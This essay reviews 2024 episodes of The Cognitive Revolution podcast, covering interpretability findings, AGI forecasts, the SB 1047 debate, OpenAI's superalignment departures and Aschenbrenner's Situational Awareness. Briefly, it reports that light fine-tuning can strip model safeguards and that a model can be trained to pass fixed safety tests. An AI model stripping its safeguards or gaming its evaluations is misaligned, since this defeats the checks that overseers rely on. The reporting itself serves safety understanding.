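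The researchers' best method was to copy one hidden state from its original text into a different prompt, then let the model continue. They trained that prompt to draw out whatever information the state contained about later tokens. At the middle layers, which worked best, the result matched the model's own later output more than 48 per cent of the time. The new prompt didn't include the original text, so the information had to come from that one state or from patterns the model had already learned about likely continuations.

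According to the show's description, even mid-sized models think several tokens ahead, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Once a text reaches "New York", the word "City" is already likely, and a model's internal state can contain that association without the model having planned anything. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports stronger evidence from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represented possible rhymes before it wrote a line of verse, and when researchers suppressed the chosen rhyme, it wrote a different line.

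In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues studied how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", GPT-J will usually continue with "slow" without being told to supply opposites. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers spoiled such prompts by shuffling the answers, then restored the normal activity of one head at a time to see which heads brought back the right answer.

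Ten attention heads accounted for much of the model's ability to pick up a task from examples. The researchers averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task, then added the ten averages together to get a single list of numbers for that task, the "function vector". They inserted it about a third of the way through the network while the model read a new word with no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French, average accuracy rose from under 6 per cent to about 57 per cent. With shuffled examples in the prompt, it rose from 39 to about 91 per cent.

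So GPT-J contains something like the instruction "give the opposite" in a form that researchers can extract and use elsewhere. This was an advance towards identifying a model's aims, which Labenz hoped interpretability would make possible. However, the tasks had short answers that are easy to mark, and an instruction to form plurals is very different from a hidden aim that a system pursues over weeks. Other research discussed on the show was less encouraging. In an episode on 27 March, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR AI, described how the safeguards on GPT-4's developer tools and the abilities of very strong Go programs had proved fragile.

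### The forecasts in late 2026

Hanson and most of the surveyed researchers gave some of the slowest forecasts that the show's listeners heard. In the January crosspost, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and in June the show's audience was reading Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. The table lists the main forecasts alongside two from November 2026. The forecasters predicted different things, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

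| Forecaster | Forecast made | What they were predicting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2023 | AGI, 50% chance | 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Machines better at every task, 50% chance | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Machines better at every occupation, 50% chance | 2116 |
| Robin Hanson | February 2024 | Full human-level AI | Within 60 to 90 years, or after a pause of centuries |
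| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation, median | 2040 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, if not more. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

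Erdil's views are more useful for judging the 2024 forecasts because Erdil counted as a sceptic by late 2026. In 2025, Erdil debated Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at the research group Epoch AI, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AGI in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 years or more. Barnett thought only one or two big obstacles remained, such as acting independently over long periods. Erdil suspected that solving each obstacle would reveal other, unforeseen ones, as had often happened before.

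By the time of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is seven years earlier than the survey's date for every task (2047) and 76 years earlier than its date for every occupation (2116). Someone who predicted 2116 today would be far outside the range of views in this debate, and Hanson's position is even further outside it.

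This makes Hanson's confidence look misplaced, since his forecast required AI to remain expensive or inadequate for most work until population fell. It does not refute the forecast, which has decades to run, and his job data still showed no revolution as of May 2025. But Erdil's argument about hidden obstacles is now a better reason to expect a long wait than Hanson's automation trend, because it allows for rapid progress on some tasks while others remain difficult.

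The newer forecasts deserve some of the same caution. According to 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward shorter timelines. The programmer Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months.

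## How did the show cover SB 1047, the end of OpenAI's superalignment team and Situational Awareness?

On 4 May 2024, the show ran a two-hour emergency episode on SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, that would set rules for the largest AI developers. Nathan Calvin spoke for it. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, spoke against it. Steve Newman, one of the creators of what became Google Docs, joined Labenz in asking the questions. All four liked technology and were wary of regulation, so they could spend most of the time on the bill itself.

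### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies develop AI systems, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, while other state efforts dealt with what those systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as the spread of biological weapons. Labenz, who had read it closely, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the threshold was mass casualties or $500 million of damage to things like critical infrastructure.

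The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. It also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one of that size. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was still in training, would reach about 40 per cent of the threshold. Labenz estimated that its computing would cost roughly $200 million at market prices, so a model at the threshold would cost about $500 million.

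Before training such a model, the developer had to consider whether it had good technical reasons to believe the model couldn't cause harm on that scale. A developer with such reasons had few other obligations under the bill. Otherwise, it had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, and be able to shut the model down. After training, it had to test the model for dangerous capabilities. If it still couldn't rule them out, it could release the model only with safeguards, such as monitoring how customers used it. The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive their safety certifications.

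The developer was also responsible for modified versions of its model made by others. This mattered most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Labenz reminded listeners of Adam Gleave's finding that a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it means no harm.

### Calvin against Ball

Labenz observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already did most of what the bill required. Calvin agreed, and said the bill was meant to keep them doing it as competition grew and to hold new companies to the same standard. Ball replied that the companies already had enough reason to do it, because anyone whose model took down the power grid would face many lawsuits. He therefore thought the bill would mainly add a regulator with an incentive to protect itself from blame.

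That reply works for ordinary damage but is weaker for the disasters the bill addressed, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Calvin also thought existing liability law left developers unsure which precautions counted as reasonable, and that the bill would make this clear.

Ball's better argument was that scientists should first study the models, then agree on standards for testing them, and only then should legislators write laws that referred to those standards. No such standards existed, so in his view the bill left companies to work out safety for themselves and let the state sue them if it disliked the result. He also expected the bill to gradually outlaw open models as they became more capable, although outside scientists needed open models to develop the standards.

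Calvin said he would love to spend five years getting the rules right, but that terrible biological attacks might happen in the meantime. Ball answered that nobody had shown there weren't five years to spare. He had seen only charts of rising capability and appeals to famous names. Both admitted they were very uncertain about where AI was going. Calvin took that as a reason to start now, while Ball thought that setting a precedent as large as regulating software in advance required much firmer evidence.

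They also disagreed about where to intervene. Ball noted that the United States has no department of electricity, although people can do dangerous things with electricity. Calvin replied that governments do control plutonium at its source rather than waiting to arrest terrorists. Ball answered that people don't use plutonium on their phones. He preferred to act at a later step, and praised a new federal framework under which government-funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA equipment from suppliers that screen for known threats. Calvin liked it too. The framework suits biology, where an attacker eventually has to make something physical, but a cyberattack has no equivalent step to screen.

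Some of the dispute was about details. Ball thought $500 million was a low bar, because hackers might do that much damage by disabling a wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days. He predicted that the Frontier Model Division would keep lowering the computing threshold, since developers are always trying to get the same performance from less computing. Calvin said the division could only issue guidance on the threshold, and that the bill's drafters had considered and rejected giving it the power to make rules.

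Labenz tried to find a version both could accept. He suggested limiting the original developer's responsibility, so that someone who added, say, 25% more training would be responsible for the new model. He also suggested that the law expire after three years. Then he sketched a simpler bill, which he called SB 1048. It would list a few capabilities no AI may have, give outside testers access before release, and let them tell the public what they saw. He had a personal reason for the last provision, since OpenAI had removed him from the GPT-4 red team after he consulted people outside it.

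Ball liked the protection for testers but doubted that anyone could define a forbidden capability precisely enough, since it is unclear, for instance, what counts as a dangerous bacterium. Calvin feared that companies would pay an accounting firm to work through a checklist and consider that sufficient. Labenz interviewed Wiener within the week, and the panel reconvened in August for the show's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

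Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, including Ball, discussed the decision in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024). A year later Newsom signed SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release that quotes Newman in support, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

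### The end of the superalignment team

Events at OpenAI two weeks after the panel illustrated Calvin's worry about voluntary promises. In July 2023, the company had set up a superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours.

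On 17 May Leike publicly gave his reasons. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that safety had come second to "shiny products", and that his team had struggled for months to get the computing power it needed. He wanted the company to do far more to prepare for its next models. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups.

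Labenz and Mowshowitz had just finished recording their episode on OpenAI's and Google's new assistants when Leike's statement appeared, so they recorded a bonus session, which The Cognitive Revolution released on 19 May. They worked from Leike's statement, a short reply from chief executive Sam Altman and the day's news reports. Altman had agreed that there was much more to do and promised a longer answer. Mowshowitz called the reply graceful and said Altman now had to do what he had promised.

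Labenz was most troubled by the dispute over computing power. He could imagine Altman defending a difference of opinion between a safety team and a product team, but not a refusal to supply what the company had promised. TechCrunch had reported that the team asked for only a fraction of its promised 20 per cent and often did not get it. That 20 per cent was a share of OpenAI's computing power in 2023. Mowshowitz expected the company to have ten times as much within two years, which would reduce the team's share to 2 per cent of the total. Labenz guessed about 5 per cent, and couldn't see why a company would accept such a damaging story to hold back so little computing power. Mowshowitz thought the shortage was only the last straw, after months in which Sutskever had lost influence and each departure had made the remaining staff less trusting.

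He concluded that people should regard OpenAI as an ordinary fast-growing startup with a culture hostile to safety, until it proved otherwise. The claim about its culture is harder to support than the rest, because Leike was one side of a dispute and the two men had not heard from the people who allocated the computing power. But the promise was public and included a specific number, which makes it better evidence than a general complaint about culture.

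Mowshowitz had never expected the team's first plan to work, and had once tried in person to persuade Leike of this and failed. But he expected Leike and Sutskever to run experiments, see their ideas fail and try others, and he valued that. John Schulman, another co-founder, now took over responsibility for long-term safety. He had led the final stage of training for OpenAI's current models. Labenz had heard Schulman tell Dwarkesh Patel that AGI might be two or three years away and admit that there was no robust plan for it. Mowshowitz could accept that admission from someone starting afresh. He was more worried that Schulman would rely on the training methods that already made chatbots behave, since Leike had said they would not be enough for systems smarter than people.

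### Silence as a condition of leaving

Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Mowshowitz was surprised that this was legal. SB 1047 would protect whistleblowers, but he questioned how that would help someone who would lose millions of dollars by speaking. California already refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and he thought a lifetime ban on criticism was much worse. Labenz proposed amending the bill to ban clauses like OpenAI's.

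The clauses also weaken an argument Mowshowitz had made a little earlier, that nobody needed to act that week because Leike or Sutskever would have said so if they had feared an imminent disaster. That is a reasonable inference about Leike, who had just criticised the company in public. But Sutskever had said very little, and with agreements like these in use, an outsider could not learn much from his reticence.

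In his first analysis of SB 1047, Mowshowitz mostly looked for places where it went too far. He still didn't want harsher criminal penalties, because even the existing one, for perjury, had caused a panic. But he now thought the core of the bill mattered more than before. As he described it, a company must say what it is doing about safety and why it thinks that is enough, and is held accountable if it lies.

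Labenz asked whether the bill should also insist on outside testing, which it required only "as appropriate". Mowshowitz said a fixed list of tests would fail, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. He said a company that cared about safety would investigate a strange result even when the model had technically passed, and that outsiders have to do the testing if a developer can't be trusted to do this. He still trusted OpenAI not to cheat on ordinary benchmarks.

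Labenz ran through the options for people outside OpenAI half in jest, starting with chaining oneself to the company's fence, as a protester had done that week. App developers could switch to Claude, or supporters of the bill could press harder. Mowshowitz wanted to wait for Altman's full answer, but said businesses choosing a supplier should count OpenAI's weak safety culture as a risk to themselves. Apart from freeing employees to speak, he had little advice specifically for them. He told anyone working on AI safety that the work is worth doing even if it barely changes the odds, and that people who need a long holiday to keep going should take one.

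He also offered one hopeful development, a technique called SOPHON from researchers in China. It makes further training on a chosen subject almost ineffective, so that someone who downloads an open model can't easily teach it dangerous biology, for example. If it worked well, it would ease the conflict over open models that had divided Calvin and Ball. Labenz explained in June that the researchers had so far tried it on image models, and Mowshowitz pointed out that developers would have to name every dangerous subject in advance.

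### What came out afterwards

Altman responded about equity on 18 May, after the recording and a day before the release. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

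Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also replied to Leike at length on 18 May. They wrote that OpenAI had helped make the world aware of AGI's risks, that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI, and that safety work would have to keep improving with each model. They didn't mention the 20 per cent. Before the end of May, OpenAI formed a safety and security committee with Altman as a member, and Leike joined Anthropic to continue his research. Schulman followed him there in August.

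The hosts were right to take the reports about equity seriously, and OpenAI backed down on that issue within a week. OpenAI also replied at length about the computing promise, but didn't answer the hosts' main complaint.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner had also been on the superalignment team. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over what it regarded as a leak, which Aschenbrenner describes as asking outside experts for comments on a safety document. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He also started an investment fund based on that expectation.

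The abstract for a talk he gave that September, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), sets out the calculation. Developers were increasing the computing power they used by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms added about as much again, by getting more out of each operation. Over four years the two multiply to

$$10^{(0.5+0.5)\times 4} = 10{,}000$$

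He also counted the gains from "unhobbling", which means turning a chatbot that only answers questions into an agent that can use tools and finish long tasks. He compared the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the jump from a preschooler to a bright high-school student, and he expected another of that size by 2027. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If computing power grew only half as fast as he assumed, the total would be about 1,000-fold.

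The Cognitive Revolution discussed Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* on 8 June in *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*. Crivello, who founded Lindy, a company that builds AI agents, had slept five hours the night before because of what he was reading. Patel published a long interview with Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same week, on the day the essay came out. Mowshowitz's response, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, accepted the timeline for the sake of argument and focused on its consequences.

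Neither Labenz nor Crivello could find a major flaw in the forecast. When Labenz asked for the best case that AGI would not arrive, Crivello first suggested that developers would run out of data. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A common rule of thumb is that training data should grow with the square root of computing power, so a hundredfold increase in computing calls for ten times the data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Ten times that is 150 trillion, more than the 100 trillion Labenz and Nick Gannon had looked for in April.

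Crivello thought the data problem could be solved, but he saw spending as another limit. Much of the recent growth came from spending more money, and nobody can keep multiplying a budget that has reached a trillion dollars. He therefore expected AGI either by the early 2030s or not for another decade. He also expected GPT-5 before the end of 2024, but it came out just over seven months after the year ended.

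Labenz was more troubled by what the essay recommended. Aschenbrenner expected the United States and China to race for AI supremacy. He hoped America would stay far enough ahead to solve the safety problems in time, then offer China a share of the benefits. Labenz said he would rather risk working with the Chinese government than try to solve safety in a hurry during such a race. He had spent days looking for an argument that a small lead in AI would not be decisive, which might calm both governments. He had not found one, and he admitted he was looking because he wanted it to be true. Crivello doubted that removing China from the race would help much, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already racing one another for profit.

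Crivello proposed ending the release of open models and spending tens of billions of dollars on alignment in a new Manhattan Project. Labenz worried that such a government project would soon turn into an effort to beat China. Both men called themselves libertarians and now leaned towards supporting SB 1047. Labenz thought he might start calling for a pause in building larger models after GPT-5. The venture capitalist Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz gave a different perspective in the 28 June episode, *AI Safety Regulations*, which has chapters on scaling laws, the limits of computing and regulation.

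Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast still has a year to run. Dubach checked the essay's dated predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security crackdown Aschenbrenner expected. His forecast about agents has done well, given how much software work they now complete. Patel's November 2026 forecast for AI research is close to Aschenbrenner's date, while Erdil's median for full automation is 13 years later. AGI by the end of 2027 is possible, but those forecasts suggest that date is a little early for research and much too early for the rest of the economy.
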